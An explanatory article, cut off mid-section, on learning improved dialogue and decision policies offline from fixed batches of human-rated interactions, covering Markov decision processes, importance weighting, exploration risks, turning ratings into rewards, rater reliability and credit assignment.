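# Off-Policy Learning from Fixed Batches of Human-Rated Trajectories

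## What is recorded, and the terms needed to discuss it

Off-policy learning from fixed batches of human-rated trajectories is a way to improve a system that interacts with people (a chatbot, a tutoring program, a device that delivers a medical treatment) without letting it experiment on them. Developers take past interactions that people have rated and use only those records to work out a better rule for choosing the system's actions. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. "Off-policy" means that the records come from a different rule than the one being learned.

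Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support chatbot that a parcel has not arrived. The two exchange messages until one side ends the conversation, and the customer then rates it from 1 to 5. Many ratings of this kind exist. In the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built bots for small talk with users of Amazon's voice assistant, people started more than a million conversations. According to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), each user was asked one question at the end: how they felt, from 1 to 5 stars, about speaking with the bot again. This question is about whether users want more conversation, so a bot could score well on it while getting its facts wrong.

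### The conversation as a decision process

The usual model for such data is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over initial states, a reward at every step, and a discount factor.

The situation is normally everything said so far. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for support and sales conversations. The reason is the Markov condition, which requires that the next situation depend only on the present situation and action. The customer's last message alone would break this condition, since a bare "no" means different things after different questions. The full history solves this problem, but it does not reveal what the customer never typed, such as how much patience they have left. *Reinforcement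 Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats this as partial observability, where the system sees only part of the true state of the world, and there too the whole past is a better basis for action than the latest observation.

Researchers can define an action in different ways. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues treat each complete reply as one action. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, with a vocabulary of 20,000. The possible tokens are few enough to list, but the learning algorithm must then attribute one rating at the end to choices spread over thousands of tokens. Using whole replies reduces the number of decisions to a handful per conversation, but there are too many possible replies to list, and hardly any will appear twice in the records in the same words.

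The reward is a number attached to a step. When the only rating comes at the end, every step but the last has reward zero. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) set up their problem this way in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*. A human return is a rating or outcome that one person gives for a whole interaction, so it does not show which reply earned the score. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do not assume that the score splits into contributions from single turns. Some designs collect more feedback. Jaques and colleagues, for example, let users press a button to like or dislike a particular reply. Other designs have no ratings. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) starts from a fixed set of conversations led by experts and must infer the reward from what the experts did.

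A transition is one recorded step, consisting of the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the situation $s'$ that followed. A conversation with four replies and a rating of 4 gives four transitions, the first three with reward 0 and the last with reward 4. In order, these transitions form a trajectory, the record of one whole interaction. The batch is the set of recorded trajectories, which stays fixed during learning. Jaques and colleagues' batch held 46,061 pairs of user input and bot response, or 45,179 after they removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs.

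A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in a situation. It is usually probabilistic, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The logging policy, often called the "behaviour policy", is the policy that produced the batch. It can be a mixture of several programs, as it was for Jaques and colleagues, who trained over 40 dialogue models before they put bots online to talk to people. It can also be the behaviour of people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the records are the treatment histories of real patients, the actions are tests and treatments, and the logging policy is the way the physicians chose them. The target policy is the new policy that somebody wants to evaluate or learn.

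### Return and expected return

The discounted return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $t$ counts the steps from zero, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the return of a rated conversation is its rating. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a rating of 4 after four replies is worth $0.9^3 \times 4 \approx 2.92$ at the start of the conversation, and the same rating after eight replies is worth only about 1.91. Discounting therefore penalizes longer conversations. Mukherjee and colleagues need this penalty in one version of their task, in which a bot decides how many clarifying questions to ask. Each answer makes a correct final response more likely, so without a penalty the bot could keep asking indefinitely.

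A policy does not fix which trajectory will happen, because users differ and the policy itself draws at random. It fixes a probability for each one:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor, $d_0$, is the probability of the opening message. After that each step contributes two factors, the chance that the policy picks the recorded reply and the chance $T$ that the user responds as recorded. The expected return of the policy is the average over all trajectories, weighted by these probabilities:

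$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

For the support bot with $\gamma = 1$, $J(\pi)$ is the mean rating that users would give if the shop ran policy $\pi$ on all of them. Nearly everything in this field is an attempt to estimate or raise $J$. The developers control only $\pi$. The customers determine $d_0$ and $T$, which are unknown, and developers working offline cannot collect new interactions to learn more about them.

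### The long-run value of an action

A reply can be worth sending though it earns nothing at once. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, measures this: it is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Splitting that return into the first reward and all the rest gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a') \Big]$$

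The value of a reply equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the ways the user might respond. The value of that situation is the average Q-value of the replies the policy might give there. If the conversation ends, the discounted value is zero.

The developer's choice of discount factor can change which action is better even when users behave the same way, as an example with invented numbers shows. The customer has reported the missing parcel, and the bot can either send a standard apology, which ends the conversation with a mean rating of 3.5, or ask for the order number. Seven customers in ten supply the number, and from there the mean rating under the policy is 4.5. The other three leave at once and give a 2. With $\gamma = 1$, asking has an expected value of $0.7 \times 4.5 + 0.3 \times 2 = 3.75$, which is higher than the apology's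 3.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of asking falls to $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 4.5 + 0.3 \times 2 \approx 3.44$, which is lower than 3.5.

For the best possible policy, the average over next replies becomes a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \Big]$$

Q-learning adjusts its estimates until the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation agree. The equation takes a maximum over every available reply, including those that no user rated, and this causes much of the trouble with fixed batches.

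A simpler way to get Q-values from records is to train a model to predict the rating that followed each reply. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues do this, but they point out that the final rating reflects how the logging policy carried on after the reply. The model therefore learns the reply's value under the logging policy, and estimating its value under any other policy requires a correction or a method built on the Bellman equation.

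The contextual bandit is the special case in which the action does not influence which situation comes next. For example, showing an advertisement to one visitor does not determine who visits afterwards. Murphy's other example is a clinical trial, where the situation is a patient's features and the action is the treatment. In either example, the second term of the Bellman equation does not affect the decision, so only an action's expected immediate reward matters.

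### Three distinctions

People who work with such data often use "off-policy", "offline" and "off-policy evaluation" loosely, as if they were one idea. They answer separate questions.

An on-policy method learns from recorded actions chosen by the policy it is evaluating or improving, while an off-policy method can also learn from actions chosen by another policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) classify the widely used algorithm PPO as on-policy and the Q-learning algorithm DQN as off-policy. They add that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each interaction because it can reuse old ones.

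Learning is offline if no new data arrive while it runs, and online otherwise. DQN is off-policy because it learns from stored old transitions, but it was designed for online use and keeps adding new transitions as it plays. Levine and colleagues note that such an algorithm could be made offline by filling its store from the batch and collecting no new experience, but they warn that not every algorithm still works after this change. They also avoid the older name "batch reinforcement learning", because "batch" can also mean one of many successive sets of data.

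Commercial practice often sits in between. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues describe a "batch online" cycle in which a company runs the current policy for days or weeks, retrains on the logged conversations and deploys the result. Each retraining is offline, and the cycle as a whole is online. They see a reason to go back for fresh data: repeated improvement on the same records can quickly push a policy towards replies unlike any in them. (Their own experiments used six simulated negotiation tasks, with a language model in place of the customer.)

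The last distinction is between evaluating a policy and learning one. Evaluation estimates $J(\pi)$ for a target policy. On-policy evaluation means letting the bot talk to people and averaging their ratings, while off-policy evaluation means estimating the same number from conversations that other bots held. Learning searches through many policies for one with a high $J$. Most learning algorithms include some evaluation step, but errors in that step matter more during a search, since a policy can rank first merely because its estimate is too high.

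| What the shop does | Whose actions are in the data | New data during the work | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages last month's ratings of the bot now in use | on-policy | offline | evaluation |
| Estimates from the same records what a redesigned bot would earn | off-policy | offline | evaluation |
| Adjusts the bot after each conversation, using that conversation only | on-policy | online | learning |
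| Retrains every night on all conversations so far, with the bot still in service | off-policy | online | learning |
| Trains a new bot on last year's records and nothing else | off-policy | offline | learning |

The last row is off-policy learning from a fixed batch. The second row is the check a careful developer makes before letting customers use the new bot.

### Probabilities in the log

Besides the situation, action and rating, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists a fourth item for every logged decision, the probability with which the logging policy chose the action. This probability is needed to compute the importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the logging policy's. A weight of 4 means that the target policy is four times as likely as the logging policy to give the recorded reply.

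Slivkins also observes that this part of logging often goes wrong in practice. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes how editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock an item in place, overriding the learning system's choice. A typical log then records the editors' decision but not what the system had picked. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), an account of a working support bot, recommends logging decisions and their probabilities in a separate channel from ordinary diagnostics, because faults in these records can break training or make later evaluation wrong. When the logging policy was a person, there is no probability to record. Jiang, Dai and colleagues regard estimating one afterwards as a hard problem in itself, and chose a method that does not need one.

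Even correct probabilities help only if the recorded situation contains everything that influenced the choice of action. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) formally requires that, given the recorded situation, the choice be independent of the rewards that the possible actions would have brought. Randomising by a known rule guarantees this independence. Suppose instead that a supervisor at the shop hears some customers shouting on the phone and switches their chats to a more apologetic reply. The log contains the reply and the low rating but not the shouting, so the apologetic reply looks worse than it is.

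Coverage is the degree to which the batch contains the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. No formula can make up for missing coverage, because a reply that the logging policy never gave has no rating to reweight.

### An example with three replies

The following example is small enough to work by hand. It has one situation, the customer with the missing parcel, and three possible replies, A, B and C. The bot sends one reply, the customer rates it from 1 to 5, and the conversation ends, so this is a bandit problem and discounting has no effect. The batch contains ten conversations.

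| Reply | Logging policy | Target policy | Conversations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | mean 3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 and 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The ten ratings add up to 33, so their mean is 3.3, which is an on-policy estimate of the logging policy's average rating. It is not a good estimate for the target policy, which would send B to most customers, because B's ratings average 4.5. But only two people rated B. If the second had given a 1 instead of a 4, B's mean would be 3, the same as A's, and the ratings would give no reason to prefer the target policy.

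The importance weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for A and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for B, so any estimate that uses them depends most on those same two people. C has no weight because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. This doesn't affect a comparison of the target policy with the logging policy, since neither ever sends C. But a learning algorithm that can choose any of the three replies needs a value for C, and the batch provides no way to estimate it.

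## Which risks to users a fixed batch removes, and which remain

The shop could find out how good reply C is by sending it to some customers and reading their ratings. An online learner does this routinely, which exposes customers to replies that may turn out badly. Learning from a fixed batch avoids much of that risk, but some customers had to talk to the logging policy to produce the batch, and some will be the first to talk to the new policy.

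### What live learning costs users

A system that always sends the reply it rates highest learns nothing about the others, so an online learner has to try other replies on purpose. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the system picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the shop sets ε at 5% and the bot holds 100,000 conversations of ten replies each. Of the million replies, about 50,000 are random. The chance that a conversation contains no random reply is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 40,000 conversations contain at least one. Many of these replies will do no harm, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

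Early in training the other 95% may be bad too. Su, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management*, note that reinforcement learning with neural networks performs poorly at first, which is especially a problem with real users. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) shows how poor a start can be. Callers to a telephone service for finding restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge pressed 1 or 0 to say whether they had got what they wanted. With a policy that acted at random, they rated 36.3% of 114 calls a success, compared with 85.7% of calls with a policy trained beforehand on a simulated user. In one early call from the live training, a caller who wanted a pub asked whether it allowed children. The system answered with the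 pub's phone number, and later asked the caller to confirm a search for a French restaurant.

Learning from a fixed batch matters more when a bad action does harm that can't be undone. A customer who gets an odd reply can ask again, but a patient who has undergone brain stimulation with the wrong settings can't go back and have it done with the right ones, and a student who fails a course after poor tutoring keeps the grade. Brain stimulation and tutoring are therefore natural places to learn from old records. With paid raters, the objection to collecting new ratings is mostly money, since every policy a developer wants to try needs another round.

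### Mistakes on paper

An offline learner also produces bad policies, but developers can find them before users do. In an early example from spoken dialogue research, *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) used 1,683 recorded dialogues in which people booked travel with eight different systems. They chose a fixed set because new dialogues with people are expensive and trial-and-error training is tedious for users. The usual way to avoid both problems was to train on a simulated user, but errors in the simulation then carry over into the policy.

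The researchers scored dialogues by how many booking details the system had collected and confirmed, minus a point for each system action, with a maximum of 197. The eight original systems averaged 103.6, while the plain reinforcement learning policy averaged 34.9. It chose actions at the start of a call that belong at the end, and kept asking for information the user had already given. A hybrid policy, which avoided actions that were rare in the records, scored 140.3. This comparison somewhat favours the hybrid, because a built-in rule ended its dialogues after the first flight offer. When the researchers cut the original dialogues off at the same point, their average rose to 127.1, and the best of the eight systems reached 148.9. The researchers tested the learned policies on simulated users, so no traveller had to deal with the plain policy's mistakes, whereas learning on a live line would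 have exposed callers to them.

The same team had already tested an earlier policy learned from these records with real users. In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson adapted it from flights to tourist information and compared it with a hand-coded policy in 180 dialogues with 18 people. Users thought they had completed 81.8% of tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with the hand-coded one. The learned policy also took fewer system turns on average, 11.6 compared with 14.9. Users did not significantly prefer either system.

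In *Sample Efficient On-Line Learning of Optimal Dialogue Policies with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2011), Pietquin, Geist and Chandramohan argued that standard methods try more or less random changes on users, who may find the resulting behaviour unacceptable. A learner should instead watch a policy that is acceptable but not optimal, and work out a better one. On a simulated restaurant task, their algorithm needed about 100 dialogues generated by a simple policy to come close to the optimum. *Sample-Efficient Batch Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management Optimization* likewise reports good policies from a few hundred dialogues. These numbers do not carry over to a bot that writes its own text, because the restaurant system chose among 13 actions, while Jaques and colleagues' chatbots chose among 20,000 tokens.

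### Time to check the feedback

Storing feedback before learning from it lets developers discard some of it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) consider it too risky to update a public system directly from its users' ratings, which may be adversarial, inappropriate or unrepresentative. Honest ratings can also do damage if the learner credits the wrong part of an output.

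Jaques and colleagues give Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, as their example of what can go wrong. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning and reported that it was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust. Tay is weaker evidence for offline learning than its fame suggests. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot's "commenting skills", and Tay began by parroting people before it generated offensive messages of its own. A bot can parrot without learning anything, so offline training would not have prevented the parroting. Offline training would, however, have let Microsoft remove the abuse before the bot learned from it. Jaques and colleagues filtered their batch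 for this reason, removing only about 2% of it.

Well-meant ratings need checking too. Gašić and colleagues gave each caller a task, so they could compare the ratings with what the system had delivered. During live learning, callers rated 57% of the incomplete calls as successful. The researchers then trained one policy offline on 1,952 of the recorded dialogues and another on only the 1,362 of these in which the rating agreed with the task record. They tested both policies on simulated callers and concluded that accurate rewards are crucial. The shop could not copy this filter exactly, because it doesn't know what each customer came for.

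A stored batch can also serve purposes nobody had in mind when it was collected. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, designed their reward functions after the conversations. They used one batch of 14,232 pairs to train eight bots, each on a different reward, such as the user's positive sentiment, laughter or the length of the conversation. An online learner would have needed a separate run with people for each reward. The batch removed this need only during training, since people still had to talk to the finished bots to show which reward had worked best.

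### The exposure that remains

That batch came from people chatting for several months with bots of varying quality. The simulated study by Pietquin and colleagues shows why a developer cannot collect data from one safe policy alone. Even an off-policy algorithm cannot learn what to do in situations unlike any in its data, so they mixed random actions into a hand-written policy. Hand-written rules kept the random actions reasonable, for instance by preventing the system from asking a user to confirm a detail it had never asked for.

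A fixed batch protects users most when the records already exist, or when developers use one round of collection to train many later policies. A developer who collects a new batch to learn from still runs a live experiment on users, but can inspect the logging policy beforehand, which is impossible with a policy that changes after every conversation.

Caution during collection can limit what a later policy learns from the log. Commercial systems usually show only their most likely output, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, which protects users but leaves no alternatives in the log. A policy that performs well can also produce uninformative records. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a question-answering bot in rounds. In each round they deployed the bot to a simulated teacher, collected a full batch of feedback and retrained the bot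 on that batch. In one method the bot learned by predicting the teacher's written comment on its answer. Its accuracy over six rounds was 0.99, 0.96, 1.00, 0.30, 1.00 and 0.29. Once the bot was nearly always right, the batch contained too few negative comments, and the retrained model gave the same response to everything. That model's mistakes then supplied the missing negative comments, and accuracy recovered in the next round.

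More exploration helped only in large amounts. Accuracy still fell to 0.26 in the fourth round when a quarter of the answers were random, but stayed at 0.95 or above when half were. Li and colleagues got equally stable results by giving positive and negative comments equal weight in training, which puts no burden on users. But balancing works only if the batch contains both kinds of comments.

The first deployment of a policy learned offline is still a trial on people. Jaques and colleagues had 80 paid workers chat with their bots and rate them on five scales of 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. In their main comparison, the best offline-trained bot scored 12.18 and a plain Q-learning bot scored 8.70, but the language model from which training had started scored 16.03. A company that replaced this model with the best offline-trained bot would have made its service worse. Anybody reading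 a few transcripts would have noticed the problem with the plain Q-learning bot, which said things like "where did you say to me?" The better bots repeated themselves more than the original model did, which is harder to notice.

An average improvement can also hide a loss for some users. Lemon and colleagues describe NJFun, an earlier telephone system whose developers collected data with a partly random policy, learned a better policy from the data and tested both on 21 people. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%. The learned policy did significantly better on each person's last four tasks but slightly worse on the first two. The drop was not statistically significant, but it is relevant to a service that most callers use only once.

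### The case for bounded live exploration

Gašić and colleagues did what the exposure argument warns against by starting a telephone system from a random policy and updating it after every call. After 680 calls, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the policy trained on a simulated user, whereas conventional algorithms needed on the order of 100,000 dialogues. The experiment continued to 2,960 calls from 252 paid users over 24 days, and callers rated 76.9% of the calls successful. At the simulator-trained policy's rate of 85.7%, roughly 260 fewer calls would have failed. Those extra failures seem a minor harm when the callers are paid and asking about pubs, and learning from live calls saved the considerable work of building a simulator.

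The system also explored more carefully than an ε-greedy learner. For each action, it kept an estimate of the Q-value and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. At every turn it drew one random value for each action from the corresponding bell curve and took the action with the highest draw. Suppose the action that currently looks best has an estimated value of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action estimated at 3 with the same standard deviation will almost never draw higher. An action estimated at 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1 will draw higher about 31% of the time, and each trial makes its estimate more precise. An ε-greedy learner would try these two alternatives equally often, even though the first is already known to be worse. In simulations with 1,000 training runs, Gašić and colleagues found that rewards varied less during learning with their rule than with an ε-greedy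 rule.

A trial can be much smaller if the open question is narrow. The shop wants to know how customers would rate reply C, which staff have written and read but which is missing from its records. If ratings of C have a standard deviation of about 1, sending it to 100 randomly chosen customers gives its mean rating with a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish a mean of 4 from a mean of 4.5, and it exposes 100 people to a reply staff consider harmless.

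A fixed batch is the better choice where a bad action does lasting harm, where strangers can manipulate the feedback, or where good records of the relevant actions already exist. Live exploration is better where mistakes do little harm and somebody can vet every action in advance, especially if the records are old. As Pietquin and colleagues observe, users change their behaviour as they get used to a system, so a developer whose customers are now experienced may draw the wrong conclusions from records of new users.

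Jiang, Samanta and colleagues describe a "batch online" cycle that combines the two, and Li and colleagues followed the same pattern in their simulations. Each policy stays fixed while people use it, so staff can examine it before release, and each new batch can include a small randomised trial of replies missing from the previous batch.

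## How human ratings become rewards

The shop's batch contains star ratings, clicks, complaints and many interactions with no feedback, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for every transition. The choice of those rewards determines what the new policy will be good at.

| What people leave behind | Number in the transition | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| One to five stars at the end | The rating, often rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on the last step | Which reply earned it, and why |
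| A thumb or emoji on one reply | 1 or 0, sometimes −1 for a thumbs-down | How good or bad the reply was |
| A finished task, such as a settled parcel claim | 1 for success, 0 for failure | How much trouble it cost the customer |
| Other behaviour, such as the mood of the next message | A score that a program calculates | Whether the reply caused the behaviour |
| A judgment that an annotator adds later | The annotator's score, or a model's prediction of it | What the customer thought |

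The rescaling of stars also matters because, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out in their 2020 overview, rewards between 0 and 1 never penalize a reply. A learner that promotes each recorded reply in proportion to its reward will promote even a two-star reply, whose reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average reward solves this problem. In the batch of ten conversations, the mean is 3.3 stars, or 0.575 after rescaling, so the two-star reply would get −0.325.

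Comments lose the most information when ratings are converted to numbers. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8. They avoid the conversion by training a language model on recorded answers with the comment placed before the instruction, so that the model learns which answers attract which comments. A user can then ask for the kind of answer that draws praise. In pilot experiments, this method did at least as well as strong methods that use numerical rewards.

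Annotators can also add ratings to old records. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) does this for robots that handle objects. In reward sketching, a person watches a recorded attempt and draws a curve showing how well it is going from moment to moment. A reward model trained on these judgments labels all the stored robot experience, including attempts at other tasks, and the robot's policy learns the new task from that store alone. In some cases the policies did better than people steering the robot by remote control. The method suits robots because an onlooker can see whether a robot has picked something up, but would have to guess from a chat whether the customer was satisfied.

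### Ratings that never arrive

Most users don't rate replies. On Meta's AI chatbot, a user can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, the "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets this reaction. They gave these replies the value 1 and all others 0, so a 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it without reacting, or didn't know the reaction was available.

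Because there were so few 1s to learn from, Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, 10% of which had a Love. A model trained on this mixture overstates the odds of a Love by a factor of about 111, because $(0.1/0.9)/(0.001/0.999) \approx 111$. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the model can still predict which of two replies is more likely to get a Love, but its output is not a reliable estimate of the share of users who will give one.

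The shop could instead ignore unrated conversations, which is safe only if customers who rate resemble those who don't. If they differ in ways the log records, the shop can correct for the difference by dividing each rating by the probability that such a customer leaves one:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{o_i\, r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations, $o_i$ is 1 if customer $i$ left a rating $r_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability of leaving one. Suppose 500 customers use the shop's app and 500 use its website. The average opinion is 4 among app users, 40% of whom leave a rating, and 3 among website users, 10% of whom leave one. The true mean is 3.5, but the batch holds 200 ratings averaging 4 and 50 averaging 3, so the mean of the observed ratings is 3.8. Dividing by the probabilities counts each app rating 2.5 times and each website rating 10 times,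 which gives an estimate of 3.5.

The correction fails when customers' opinions affect whether they leave a rating. Suppose 900 satisfied customers would rate a shop 5 and 100 angry ones would rate it 1, for a true mean of 4.6. If 10% of the satisfied and 30% of the angry customers leave a rating, the batch contains 90 fives and 30 ones, with a mean of 4. The log records only that 12% of customers left a rating, and weighting everybody by the same 12% leaves the mean at 4. To correct it, the shop would have to contact some of the silent customers and ask for their ratings.

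### How far raters agree

People use rating scales differently, so one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The usual remedy is to standardise each rating by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 3 then becomes a positive reward if the rater's average is 2, and a negative one if it is 4. This requires several ratings from each person, but most of the shop's customers leave only one.

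*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measures how much standardising ratings helps, and whether people judge more reliably when they compare two outputs. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English, one at a time, on a five-point scale. Another 14 people picked the better translation in each of 400 pairs made from the same 800. Some items appeared twice, to test whether raters agreed with themselves.

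The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was almost equal for the two tasks, at 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Standardising the five-point ratings raised their alpha to 0.28, but there is no similar correction for pairs.

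People usually quote this study's figures for agreement between raters as 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for pairs. Both figures exclude raters who contradicted themselves, which left 8 of the 16 students in one group and 5 of the 14 in the other. When the researchers kept all the raters and instead dropped the translations that caused the most disagreement, agreement was slightly higher for pairs (0.35 against 0.32). Raters also agreed with themselves more often on pairs (0.51 against 0.40), though this difference was not statistically significant.

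The case for five-point ratings rests more on what a model could learn from them. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of judgment and used each model to improve a translation system. They scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on five-point ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on pairs. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, with no reward model, gave 27.5. The gains from the reward models don't come only from the human judgments, because about four fifths of the models' training used other translations, scored automatically against human ones.

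Two years later, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote in their overview that the common belief that pairwise judgments are easier had turned out to be false for machine translation. That claim is too strong for a difference in agreement of 0.23 against 0.24. Their criticism of the rest of the field is fairer: well-known work on learning from comparisons, in summarisation for example, had not checked how reliable the comparisons were. They also give a reason to prefer ratings regardless of agreement, which is that a preference between two translations doesn't show whether both are good or both are terrible. In addition, the log of a live service normally contains no pairs unless somebody creates them afterwards.

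### Stars and searches at eBay

The interest in reliability came from a failed attempt to use customer ratings to improve eBay's translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) reported it in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. They left 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles, and about half the titles had five stars.

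Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), but the experts hardly agreed with one another either. Customers gave 1 star to a title describing bush beans in three colours, and the experts gave it 4.66. The customers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and may have been rating the picture, the product or their last purchase rather than the title.

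A translation model that had never seen product titles scored 28.38 BLEU. Training it on the logged translations, weighted by their star ratings, gave 28.19, and randomising the stars gave the same score. Training it to imitate only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and using every logged translation gave 34.47. These three scores did not differ significantly. The model improved because it saw product titles, and the ratings contributed nothing measurable.

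The other source of feedback was search. When a customer types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds products and shows their titles translated back into Spanish. The researchers collected 164,065 titles that customers had clicked and gave each a reward equal to the share of its words that also occurred in the query. This reward favours translations that use the customer's own words. For example, one customer looking for a bicycle lock typed "candado", but the translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock.

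Training with this reward gave 34.52 BLEU, but imitating the same titles without it had already given 34.39, so the reward accounted for roughly 0.1 of the gain of about 6 points over the original model. The paper nonetheless presents this as the successful use of feedback. The reward had a larger effect on how well titles matched the queries, raising the match from 63.2% to 68.1%. This helps people scanning search results, but it is also exactly what the reward measured. Clicks were used only to select titles. The reward's value came from the words the customer had typed before seeing any translation, which may be why it was less noisy than the star ratings.

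### Dividing one score among many replies

The eBay reward had another advantage, since it could credit each word of a title separately. A rating for a whole conversation doesn't separate the replies in this way, and the obvious ways of dividing it among them have drawbacks. Suppose a conversation with four replies earns 5 stars and one with eight replies earns 3. If the shop copies the rating into every transition, the returns without discounting are 20 and 24, so the lower-rated conversation gets the higher return. Dividing the rating by the number of replies makes each return equal the rating, but it gives a rude reply as much credit as the one that found the parcel. The usual convention is to put the whole rating on the last step. This avoids judging the earlier replies in advance, and the algorithm has to estimate their value by comparing many conversations.

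When people react during an interaction, the timing helps show which actions they are rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a robot with live human feedback using eligibility traces, a running record of recent actions in which each action's share shrinks at every step. If the share halves each time, a thumbs-down after the fourth reply counts fully against that reply, half as much against the third, a quarter against the second and an eighth against the first. The researchers also assigned feedback to slightly earlier actions, because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. Traces work badly when a conversation goes wrong in its first reply but is rated only at the end, because the first reply gets the smallest share of the rating. Some researchers instead train a model to reconstruct the reward for each step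 from final ratings, and a later section reports how well that has worked.

### Ratings that depend on the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues used a virtual dog to demonstrate another defect in old ratings. Online workers had to teach the dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided green squares. In the first two rounds, some workers saw the dog cut through the green squares, some saw it take a detour, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, all the workers saw it take the detour. They rated each move from −50 to 50.

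Workers rated the change from the behavior they had come to expect. The dog's first move in the third round was the same for every worker, but its average rating was 9.8 from those whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had always taken the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

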